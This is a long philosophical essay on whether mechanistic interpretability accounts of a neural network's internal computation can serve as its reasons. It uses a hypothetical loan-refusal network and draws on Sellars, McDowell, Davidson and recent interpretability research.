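# Can a mechanistic account of a neural network's computation serve as its reasons?

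## What a mechanistic account says, and what counts as a reason

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by finding the internal processes that cause its outputs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training but do not write the procedure the network learns, and in almost all cases do not understand it. When a network takes part in a decision about someone, that person may ask for the reasons. They could look for them in an account of the network's internal causes, but philosophers have long distinguished the reasons for a decision from its causes, and they disagree about how the two relate.

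In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a network that refuses a loan when the applicant's score is 0 or below. One applicant scores −1.2. The bank's engineers examine the network's internals and list what pushed the score up or down.

| Label | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "recent missed payments" | −0.9 |
| "short address history" | −0.5 |
| "income" | +0.4 |
| some 200 tiny features, together | −0.2 |
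| Total | −1.2 |

The applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, and the bank sends the list. Even if every number on it is right, whether the list gives the reasons for the refusal depends on what the numbers and words stand for, and on what a reason is.

### Activations, features and labels

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs are the layer's activations. For example, one unit in a layer might have a weight of 2 on missed payments and −1 on years at the current address. For someone with two missed payments and one year at the address, its activation is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. For someone with no missed payments and five years at the address, the sum is −5, so the activation is zero. The weights are fixed after training, while the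 activations depend on the input.

Single units in large networks are rarely so easy to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept across many units. They therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the space of activations. If two units have activations of 3 and 4, and the direction for missed payments is (0.6, 0.8), the strength of that feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Two units can even represent three features, with directions set 120 degrees apart, but the features then interfere with each other. An input that activates one at strength 1 also registers as −0.5 on the other two. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once.

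Nobody knows these directions in advance, so researchers often look for them by training a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of features from a much longer list, then rebuilds the activations from that combination. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and the use of many features at once. A layer with 1,000 activations might come out as 30 active features from a list of 20,000. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress that this procedure depends on theory, because anyone who uses it has already assumed that features are sparse and combine by simple addition.

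The autoencoder supplies unnamed directions, which people or another model then label by reading through the inputs on which each feature is active. If the inputs are all files with arrears in the past year, they write "recent missed payments". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use the word "feature" both for the internal component and for the thing in the world that it represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the thing represented the content. The labels in the bank's list are claims about content, so they could be wrong even if the numbers correctly measure each vehicle's effect on the score.

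### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a group of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the standard example, in which a language model receives "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of the model's components find an earlier "A", and others pick out whatever came directly after it. Together they implement a rule: find the last time the current token appeared and repeat what followed it.

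A component can be active when a behaviour occurs without producing it, so researchers intervene to test whether it does. In an ablation, they remove an internal state, for instance by setting it to zero. If the contributions in the loan network simply add up and removing one leaves the others unchanged, ablating "recent missed payments" raises the score from −1.2 to −0.3, and the network still refuses the loan. Ablating "short address history" as well raises the score to +0.2, and the network approves the loan. In patching, researchers replace an internal state with the one the network had on a different input. If they patch in the missed-payments feature from another applicant, for whom it contributed only −0.1, the score rises from −1.2 to −0.4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting earlier work, treat removal as a test of whether the network uses some information, and patching as a test of whether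 it can be made to respond to one input as if it were another.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a real experiment of this kind. The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or reached it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found groups of features that they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital", and fixed these labels before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. When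 they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that an internal state representing Texas helped produce the answer, because it is hard to see how a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin could yield Sacramento. The evidence does not show that the two-step route alone produced the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a shortcut operated alongside it.

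### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram, for one input, of which features influenced which others and the output, and by how much. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out how to build one. They start from a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder only redescribes activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate the computation that a block of the network performs, so that features at one layer can feed directly into features at later ones. Each arrow in the graph then has a strength:

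influence of feature *s* on feature *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

In the loan network, a missed-payments feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.3 to the score would contribute −0.9. The values of the arrows that end at a feature add up to its total input. The bank's list is the last step of such a graph, the arrows that end at the score. A fuller graph would also trace what made the missed-payments feature active.

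The sum is exact because the method holds some things fixed. Attention components in a language model determine which earlier words it draws information from, and Ameisen and colleagues freeze these components at the values they had on the input in question. The graph therefore shows what information moved and where, but not why it moved. The transcoder also imitates the network imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes that make up the difference, and nobody can interpret those. The invented list omits the error nodes that a real one would include.

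Size is another obstacle. The full graph for even a short text can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune it to a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group related features by hand to make the graph readable. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they describe their published examples as the successes. Since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers elsewhere have been able to draw such graphs for models whose weights are public. The bank example, with its list of four lines, therefore assumes a much cleaner account than present methods usually produce.

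### What makes an account mechanistic

An analyst could produce a list that looks just like the bank's without examining the inside of the network. She would change one entry on the application at a time, record the scores and fit a weighted sum to the results. Her sum might also give −0.9 for missed payments. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP use roughly this procedure.

The two lists still make different claims. Hers is correct if it predicts the scores of applications like this one. The engineers' list is a claim that particular states inside the network raised and lowered the score, so it can predict perfectly and still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the first kind of success behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case that shows the difference. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic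 of clock faces, and it learned to use a Fourier transform, which roughly means that it turned the numbers into waves and combined those. Someone who described it as carrying digits the way a person does would have predicted its answers correctly but been wrong about how it reached them.

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses, some of which indicate only that an author belongs to a certain research community or that the work looks at a model's internals in some way. Their narrowest sense requires a claim about causes at the level of the network's internal representations, which rules out testing inputs against outputs or merely observing that a feature correlates with something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter definition, under which the explanation must concern the network itself (and not the larger software system around it), refer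 to things that really exist in it, trace a causal process step by step, and be refutable by experiment. Only the causal requirement matters for the question about reasons. A mechanistic account, in this sense, describes the internal causes of a network's output, and researchers test it by intervening on those causes.

Attribution graphs also rest on a fitted approximation. Ameisen and colleagues draw them from a replacement model built out of transcoder features, and in an 18-layer test model the replacement picked the same next word as the original only about half of the time. They can correct the replacement for any single input so that the outputs match exactly, but they warn that this does not guarantee that the mechanisms match. Their method differs from the analyst's in that they fit the approximation to the network's internals, then perturb the original network to see whether it responds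 as the graph predicts. A graph is a hypothesis until someone has run those tests. Ameisen and colleagues report that the network generally does respond as predicted, with some deviations.

Even a tested account may not be the only correct one. Williams and colleagues point out that the experimenter's choices affect how finely an autoencoder divides features, and they doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. A larger autoencoder might split "recent missed payments" into missed rent and missed card payments. Both versions could pass every intervention test, but the applicant would receive a different list from each.

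### Three senses of "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative from motivating reasons with the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity among children, which counts in favour of introducing it and so is a normative reason. The Chancellor's motivating reason is that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

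Suppose a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax that reduces obesity, but she does it to benefit a company. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved anyone. The reduction in obesity is a normative reason for the tax, even if the Chancellor has never heard of it. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acted, good or bad. The Chancellor's motivating reason is the benefit to the company. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened. Her corruption helps explain the tax, but it doesn't count in the tax's favour, and she need not have thought about it when deciding.

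Motivating reasons can also be false. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so nothing favours the killing even on his own terms. His belief that she was unfaithful explains why he kills her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* add that some writers use "explanatory reason" for anything that explains something else, so that ice on the road is a reason why a car skidded. In this broad sense, things without minds have reasons too, so this is the easiest sense to apply to a network.

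### The three senses applied to the loan

If the engineers' interventions confirm the list, its entries are explanatory reasons for the score, including the 200 tiny features, whatever they respond to. The entries do not fully explain the refusal, because somebody at the bank chose 0 as the cut-off and the list does not explain that choice.

A normative reason for the refusal would be a fact about the applicant or about lending. That she missed three payments in the past year might be one, if it is true and if people with such records often fail to repay. The activation of a feature is not a fact of this kind. Normative reasons do have weights of a sort. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, for example, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may outweigh this. The numbers on the list, such as −0.9 and +0.4, are the amounts by which features changed the score, not measures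 of how strongly anything counts for or against the loan. If the applicant is a nurse who moves from hospital to hospital, her short address history might be no reason at all against lending to her, and the −0.5 listed for it would still be accurate.

Motivating reasons are harder to identify here, because they require someone who acts in light of them. The staff who set the cut-off presumably had reasons for it, but they never considered this applicant, so the remaining candidate is the network. Most accounts of acting for a reason require the agent at least to believe the consideration, and an influential view adds that the agent must take it to count in favour of the action. People dispute whether anything in a loan network amounts to believing that an applicant missed payments, or to taking this as a point against her. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues have examined whether and how explanations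 in terms of reasons could be made to fit AI systems, using a case in which a human supervisor disagrees with the system. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that no current account of such explanations applies to machine-learning models.

"Because" can introduce a person's reason for acting or a cause of the action. *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag 2024) illustrates the difference with Mary, who gives her reason when she says she is going to London "because John is there". After a lecture on neurophysiology, she might also cite a cause and say that she is going because her XYZ-neurons have fired. She would unpack her bag if she learned that John was not in London, but if she learned that her XYZ-neurons had not fired, she would still go and would look for another explanation of why she was going.

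The bank's list seems to belong with the neurons. If the engineers find that they misread the missed-payments feature, they will correct the list and the refusal will stand. Yet the words on the list are about payments, which is the sort of thing a loan officer would mention. And if the record of missed payments was itself a mistake, running the corrected file through the network would change the score. This at least resembles Mary unpacking. (It would not necessarily change the outcome: without the −0.9 the score is still −0.3.)

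Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a motivating reason is, and the answer affects how far a mechanistic account could supply one. Freitag holds that Mary's reason is a mental state, her belief that John is in London. If he is right, an internal state of a network might be a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a minority view. The more common view is that Mary's reason is what she believes, namely that John is in London. On that view, no activation could itself be a reason, but what it represents might be, so it matters a great deal whether the activation is labeled correctly.

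There are four main answers to whether the bank has given the applicant its reasons. The first, which draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, is that causes cannot justify, so even a perfect list of the network's internal causes would not give her reasons. Followers of Donald Davidson reply that some causes are reasons. A person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, and it is hard to explain the difference unless that reason caused the action. Others hold that people ascribe reasons to a decision-maker by interpreting its behaviour as a whole, so the network's reasons should be sought in its pattern of decisions across many applicants. The fourth answer is that the bank can justify the refusal without looking inside the network, because the justification would rest on facts about the applicant and about sound lending, which are the same whatever happened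 in the network.

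## The objection that causes cannot justify

### Sellars and the space of reasons

The objection that even a perfect list of causes would give the applicant no reasons comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars attacked the view that knowledge rests on sensory episodes that count as knowledge whatever else the person knows, which he called the Myth of the Given. One of his examples is someone who looks at a green object and reports "This is green". Sellars thinks her report expresses knowledge only if she recognises its authority, which means knowing that reports like hers, in normal conditions, are good signs of green things. He agrees that reliability alone gives the report some authority, since a listener can infer from it that something green is there. But a thermometer is reliable about temperature in the same way, without recognising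 that it is.

The phrase "space of reasons" comes from section 36 of the essay, where Sellars writes that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. An empirical description might record what caused the state and what it usually goes with, whereas calling it knowledge credits the person with being able to defend what she says. Earlier in the essay, Sellars compares the attempt to analyse facts about knowledge wholly into other facts with the naturalistic fallacy in ethics, roughly the mistake of defining what is good in purely descriptive terms.

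Sellars also distinguishes following a rule from behaving regularly. Thunder regularly comes after lightning, but it does not follow a rule. When a person follows a rule, her knowledge or belief that the circumstances are of a certain kind helps cause what she does. The loan network regularly gives lower scores to applicants with missed payments, but by his standard this regularity alone does not show that it follows a rule.

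Sellars holds that in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things", but he thinks that justifying is a different activity.

### Excuses and justifications

The philosopher John McDowell took up Sellars's image in *Mind and World* (1994). In *Reason and Nature* (2000), a lecture that introduces the book's main ideas, he contrasts two ways of making sense of something. We can set out the reasons for and against it, as we do when we treat someone's behaviour as an action. Or we can bring it under a general law, as the natural sciences do. McDowell calls what the sciences study the realm of law. Wright's *Human Nature?* (1996), a critique of *Mind and World*, describes the space of reasons as enclosed within this larger realm. On this picture, the difficulty is explaining how our beliefs can answer to a world that acts on our senses from outside the space of reasons.

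If the world simply acts on someone and a belief results, McDowell says the impact could at most make her "exempt from blame" for the belief, as Byrne (1996) reports in *Spin Control*. It would not be a reason for holding it. Similarly, if a colleague jogs a loan officer's arm and her stamp lands on "refused", she has a causal excuse, but the excuse is no reason to refuse the applicant or to let the refusal stand. If a neural network refuses the loan, a mechanistic account of its computation could likewise clear the bank's staff of tampering with the application and still give the applicant no reason for the refusal.

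### Two senses of "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers "Why?" in a different sense. Someone can also reject the question by replying "I did not know I was doing that". Anscombe sees a danger of circularity, because it is hard to say which sense of "Why?" she means without already relying on the idea of a reason for acting. Her test therefore cannot teach what a reason is to someone who lacks the idea, but it is still useful for distinguishing intentional actions from others. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, since it begins from the questions people ask about actions rather than from mental states and causes.

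When an applicant asks a loan officer why she refused him, "You missed three payments last year" answers his question, but "A group of neurons in my frontal cortex fired" doesn't, even if it is true. Philosophers call the first kind of explanation personal and the second subpersonal, terms that go back to Daniel Dennett's work in 1969. A personal explanation makes sense of what a person did, and a subpersonal one describes how her parts work. The officer reads the file and holds the missed payments against the applicant. She needs neurons to do these things, but the neurons don't do them. Features are similarly parts of a network, so a mechanistic account describes a decision-maker's parts, if the network is a decision-maker at all.

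### The argument applied to the loan

These ideas combine into a short argument:

1. To justify the refusal, one must give considerations that support the conclusion that the bank ought to refuse the applicant.
2. The fact that something caused a decision does not support the conclusion that the decision was right.
3. A mechanistic account describes only what caused the network's output.
4. Therefore a mechanistic account does not justify the refusal.

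Suppose feature 4,112 is labeled "recent missed payments". From the facts that this feature lowered an applicant's score by 0.9 and that the score was −1.2, it doesn't follow that the bank ought to refuse the applicant. It would follow if the bank added that it ought to refuse anyone who scores 0 or below, but then the fact about feature 4,112 would be unnecessary. The bank would also have to defend the added rule, presumably by pointing out that people with such scores often fail to repay.

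The bank justifies its decision better by arguing that the applicant missed three payments, that people with such records usually fail to repay, and that it ought not to lend to people who probably won't repay. She might dispute any of these claims, but they all bear on whether to lend to her, and none mentions a feature.

An engineer might object to premise 3 because her list includes labels as well as causes. If the label is correct, feature 4,112 represents missed payments, but it does not follow that the applicant missed any. The feature would be just as active if a clerk had entered someone else's arrears in the applicant's file. The bank would need an accurate credit record to find out whether the applicant had missed payments, because inspecting the network would not show this.

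Premise 2 is too strong as it stands, because the causes of a decision can be evidence that it was right. If a doctor says that your wrist is broken, the fact that an X-ray led her to say so is a good reason to believe her. Sellars leaves room for this, since he thinks a report's reliability gives it authority if the speaker recognises it. So suppose the engineers show that the score falls in response to real signs of risk, and not to some quirk of the application form. The bank could then argue that low scores are good evidence of risk, that this applicant's score is low, and that it ought to refuse her. Here the mechanism supports one of the steps. (It could equally undermine one, if feature 4,112 turned out to respond to something the bank has no business considering.)

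With premise 2 corrected, the argument shows only that a mechanism does not justify a decision by itself; the mechanism may still be relevant to a justification. Some philosophers, whose position McDowell calls bald naturalism, would resist even this weaker conclusion because they hope to explain justification entirely in terms of natural science. They would have to say which causal relations make it true that the bank ought to refuse, and the list of contributions to the score does not help them do that.

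Byrne defends causes in a more limited way. He supposes that a reliable causal connection between the world and our beliefs is not a reason for them but a "schmeason", and asks what is so bad about having only schmeasons for what we perceive. That is a fair question about perception, since someone whose eyesight reliably leads her to believe that there is a dog in the manger when there is one may need nothing more. The loan applicant is worse off with only a schmeason, because she wants to contest the decision. If the bank tells her only that scores like hers reliably go with default, she can challenge little besides its statistics. If it tells her that it counts short address histories against people because those people are hard to trace, and she is the nurse who moves from hospital to hospital, she can reply that her employer always knows where she is.

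McDowell also requires that a person be able to state her reasons, at least minimally. Byrne grants this for the sake of argument. A woman judges that an object is square and, when asked why, says "Because it looks square". She needs the concept of a square to make and defend the judgement, but it does not follow that the visual experience she cites also involves the concept. If this is right, a loan officer could cite an activation as one of her reasons, provided she understood what it indicated, even if the activation involved no concepts. The objection therefore does not prevent people from using a mechanistic account to justify a decision, but they have to give the justification themselves.

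### Why neuroscience is in the same position

The whole argument applies equally to brains. Sending the applicant a complete account of the loan officer's neurons would not justify the refusal, just as Mary's XYZ-neurons are not her reason for going to London. People generally conclude from this that an account of neurons is the wrong place to look for a loan officer's reasons, and few conclude that the officer has none.

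A complete mechanistic account of a system does not show that the system lacks reasons. A neuroscientist could say that the officer's brain only passes electrical and chemical signals, and we would not accept this as proof that she has no reasons. The comparison counts against the common claim that a network cannot have reasons because it only multiplies and adds numbers.

The comparison also does not show that the network has reasons. If the account of the officer's brain doesn't give the applicant a reason, she can ask the officer for one, but the loan network produces only a score. McDowell would not be persuaded even if the network's internal processing resembled a brain's. Byrne quotes him as writing that a brain which goes through the motions of thought provides "no ground at all for supposing that there is a mind in there".

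### Asking a system for its reasons

The numbered argument would apply even if the bank had decided the refusal by tossing a coin, because it does not assume that the decision-maker can justify anything. Sellars and McDowell make a further claim, that states belong in the space of reasons only if they belong to someone who can give and recognise reasons. If the network cannot do this, the applicant's question is misdirected.

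Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, bases an argument about automated decisions on this idea. She starts from two fairly modest claims. The first is that how good an explanation is depends on who wants it. Engineers who ask about a car theft may want to know how the thief broke the glass, while the thief's friend wants to know why he did it. The second is that we can at least partly explain an event by finding something without which it would not have happened.

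In Taylor's main example, a bank turns down a mortgage application and says that the lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. The applicant can still ask why loan history counted. It might count as a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely because it goes with being well off, which would arguably be less fair. Taylor argues that the applicant needs a reason explanation to find out, but that asking for one already treats the source of the decision as a rational being. She thinks asking this of an automated system is as wrongheaded as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on your car, or asking a cloud to explain why it rained on you.

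Meteorologists can explain why it rained, and Taylor accepts that causal explanations may be satisfactory for natural and artificial things. The mistake is to ask a cloud "Why?" in Anscombe's special sense. The comparison is therefore a good objection to treating the engineers' list as the network's reasons, but not to their making the list.

The list might answer part of the mortgage applicant's question. Engineers could intervene on the loan-history feature and trace what activates it, which might show whether it responds to careful borrowing or to wealth. If it responds to both, there may be no further fact about which one was the network's reason for counting loan history. Training would have given the feature its weight because this improved the predictions. An underwriter who had written the same rule could at least say what she had in mind.

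Taylor considers whether a network might have reasons by proxy, from the company that uses it. She worries that companies often hide their reasons too. That is a practical problem, and she agrees that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. In the loan case, though, the staff could give reasons for their cut-off but not for taking 0.5 off this applicant's score for her short address history, because nobody at the bank decided to do that.

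Given these difficulties, Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. She admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes for which people want explanations. It would not help the loan applicant much, because the bank could have been wrong to refuse her even if its record across thousands of decisions was fair.

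A language model can produce sentences that have the form of reasons, such as "I recommended refusal because she missed three payments". Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that this is not enough for the model to give reasons, because people decide whether the sentence is correct and answer for what happens if they rely on it. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which researchers insert the representation of a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model reports it. Models sometimes do, though very unreliably. Fenoglio holds that such results establish only causal links between internal states and reports. On this view, a speaker can give a reason only within a practice where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlement to make such claims.

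Fenoglio says explicitly that no behaviour could show that a model meets this standard. This makes the view very hard to argue with, and a critic might complain that it excludes models in advance. However, Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the required position. If they could, then a model's sentence is not a justification today as much because of how banks and courts treat models as because of anything inside the models.

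### Second nature

McDowell faces a version of the objection himself. Human beings are animals, and the world affects their senses in ways that science describes. If natural events cannot be reasons, it is hard to see how anything we perceive could justify what we believe. He replies that nature includes more than the natural sciences describe. A child who grows up among people who give reasons gains the ability to justify what she says as she learns a language, and he calls this acquiring a second nature. Her responsiveness to reasons is natural, even though general laws are the wrong way to make sense of it. Her experience of a green apple can then be both an event the apple causes and a reason to believe the apple is green, because the experience draws on her grasp of concepts.

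McDowell cannot object to mechanisms on the ground that nothing in the causal order is ever a reason, since experiences are part of that order and he thinks they justify beliefs. Davidson goes further and argues that a person's reasons for acting cause her actions. McDowell contrasts two ways of making sense of things, and the same event can be understood in both ways. An activation in a network could therefore in principle be part of a reason, if the network grasped concepts, though "Feature 4,112, −0.9" would still be the wrong way to express that reason.

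The loan network does not come close to having a second nature, since it has no language. Language models are harder to judge. The fact that they began by learning patterns in text is not enough to disqualify them. Sellars thinks that people's ability to give reasons also rests on a long history of acquiring verbal habits, and that nothing early in that history needs to count as knowledge. A small child, for example, can say "green" on cue before she has any idea that such reports are reliable.

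McDowell asks for more than verbal habits. In a passage that Byrne quotes, he says that conceptual capacities must belong to a whole system of concepts, and that their possessor must continually adjust her thinking to experience. A language model whose weights are fixed can adjust only within a conversation. It may well withdraw its recommendation when the applicant shows that the missed payments belonged to someone else. A person responding to reasons would do the same, but the model could also be following a habit of producing the sort of text that usually comes after a correction. One way to test this is to have the applicant push back without evidence. If the model withdrew its recommendation just as readily, it would be hard to maintain that it had been responding to reasons the first time.

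## The reply that some causes are reasons

### Davidson on acting for a reason

Even if a cause cannot justify a decision by itself, it might still be someone's motivating reason for making it. Many mid-twentieth-century philosophers rejected this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, they held that giving a person's reasons means showing how the action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour, and that this has nothing to do with the laws that causal explanations rely on. Davidson argued against this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning the consensus so thoroughly that people now often regard the causal view as obvious.

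Davidson calls the reason for which someone acts a primary reason, and it consists of a pro-attitude and a belief. A pro-attitude is anything that disposes a person favourably towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, an urge or a sense of duty. The belief is that the action is of that kind. If a man flips a switch to light a room, his primary reason consists of wanting to light the room and believing that flipping the switch will do it.

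Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant. He wants to avoid bad loans, and he believes that lending to someone with her missed payments would be one. He also wants to keep people with her accent out of the bank, and he believes that refusing her will help. Either pair makes sense of the refusal, but he may have acted on only one of them. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, separates the claim that a primary reason consists of a pro-attitude and a related belief from the further claim that it causes the action. Davidson needs the further claim to distinguish the reason the officer acted on from one he merely had. If he refused her only because of her accent, the missed payments were a reason he had but didn't act on, and "because" here seems to be causal. Davidson's opponents can still try to explain "because" in another way, as some have, so this is more a challenge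 to them than a proof that he is right.

The applicant has an interest in knowing which it was, but her file would look the same either way. If Davidson is right, the answer depends on what happened inside the decision-maker, which is what a mechanistic account describes.

Some of Davidson's opponents argued that wanting to light the room can't cause lighting it, because a cause must be independent of its effect and these two are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that such connections hold between descriptions, not between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its meaning alone, but the event it refers to, perhaps the dropping of a cigarette, still caused the fire. He answered the worry about laws similarly. A hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, though there are no laws about newspaper pages. The law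 applies to the same two events under other descriptions, perhaps those of physics.

One event can therefore have both a physical description and a description that makes sense of an action. "Feature 4,112 had an activation of 3" and "the network registered that the applicant had missed three payments" might describe the same event. The engineers may still have found a reason even if they describe it in technical terms. But they haven't necessarily found one, since most physical events have no description that makes sense of an action.

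### The climber

Davidson raised a serious problem for his own account in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens, though he never chose to let go. As *On deviant causal chains* points out, his belief and desire make sense of what happened and also caused it, but they caused it in the wrong way. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way would be.

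A network could go wrong like this too. Imagine one in which the missed-payments feature has no direct connection to the score, which is the contribution from income minus 0.6. The network also rescales its activations to keep their overall size the same, as many real networks do. For an applicant with no missed payments, income contributes +1.0, so the score is +0.4 and the network approves the loan. For an applicant with the same income and three missed payments, the missed-payments feature is so active that the rescaling shrinks income's contribution to +0.4, so the score is −0.2 and the network refuses the loan.

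Ablating the missed-payments feature would turn the refusal into an approval, so the feature caused the refusal. What it represents would also make sense of a refusal. But any equally active feature would have had the same effect, even one that represented a long record of punctual payments. Engineers could discover this by switching off the missed-payments feature and activating an unrelated one just as strongly. So showing that a state caused the output doesn't by itself show that what the state represents was the reason.

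### Five conditions

Applied to a network, Davidson's account and the climber suggest five things that a mechanistic account would have to show before anyone could call what it describes a motivating reason:

1. A state in the network has propositional content, which means that it represents something that could be true or false, such as that the applicant missed three payments.
2. Something plays the part of a goal or standard, such as avoiding loans that people will not repay.
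3. A link between the two makes the output sensible, such as the information that people who miss payments often fail to repay.
4. The state causes the output through that link.
5. If the content changes, the output changes in a way that suits the new content.

The bank's original network, in which the contributions add up, does fairly well on content. "Recent missed payments" is not a proposition, but the network reads one application at a time, so an active feature can be taken to represent that this applicant has missed payments. In a language model that reads a long file, the same feature might instead be active because the applicant's guarantor missed payments. Williams and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether researchers had extracted a language model's belief, as they claimed, when they could tell from its activations whether a sentence was true. The philosophers Levinstein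 and Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content.

The goal is harder to find. Training adjusted the network's weights to better predict who would repay, but that was the aim of the people who ran the training, and the finished network need not represent it. The staff also chose the cut-off of 0. One test is to change the goal. If the bank told a loan officer to look for customers who would pay the most in late fees, the officer would start counting missed payments in an applicant's favour, but the network would keep subtracting 0.9 for them until somebody retrained it. Perhaps the staff supply the goal and the network supplies something like the belief, but then the reason belongs to the bank as a whole, and the engineers' list contains only half of it.

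The link between missed payments and refusal is the weight of −0.3 from the feature to the score. Training produced this weight because people with missed payments often failed to repay. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's weights would encode its standing beliefs and its activations would encode its current judgements. On that view, the weight might be a crude belief about borrowers in general. Nobody can state such a link for the 200 tiny features, so the engineers cannot show that these are more than explanatory reasons.

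Missed payments lower the score through the weight rather than by crowding out income, so the network avoids the climber's problem. Its score also moves in the right direction when someone corrects a mistake in the file. But the network responds to only a narrow range of information. A loan officer who learned that the bank's computer failure had caused the missed payments would disregard them. The network cannot do this unless the application form has a place for that information.

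### Looking for beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes that researchers look directly for the states that Davidson's account requires, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside are different attitudes to the same proposition. He calls this search propositional interpretability, and argues that researchers need to find more than active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to find the system's attitude to the proposition. Chalmers points out that a system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, or might have this as a goal, and an engineer who found only the proposition could not tell which.

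He tries to avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds by using broader notions than belief and desire. In his sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. This makes it easier for a machine to count as having a goal, but the loan network still seems to lack one. If someone turns the thermostat up to 75, it heats the room further, but the engineers know of no setting inside the loan network that they could change to make it seek a different kind of borrower.

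The programme's practical aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, building a second system that takes in the facts about a network's computation and surroundings and lists the network's attitudes over time. In his example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A goal and a judgement that lead to an action are very close to Davidson's primary reason. A complete log might be endless, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, raining or Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active or important attitudes.

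He would also like the log to show a system's reasons, perhaps by linking two attitudes whenever the earlier one plays a substantial role in forming the later one. This criterion is not strict enough. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight played a substantial role in loosening his grip, so a log that extended such links to actions would wrongly list the wish as his reason for letting go.

Present methods are far from producing a thought log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. The methods work best on simple states that resemble beliefs. In one experiment he describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play Othello. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When they altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white, the network chose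 moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the activations represent the board and that the network responds appropriately when what they represent changes. However, the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the probes, and they needed a separate probe for each proposition.

Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on combining concepts. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country, and so could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Engineers would need something like this to tell whether the network represented the applicant or her guarantor as having missed the payments.

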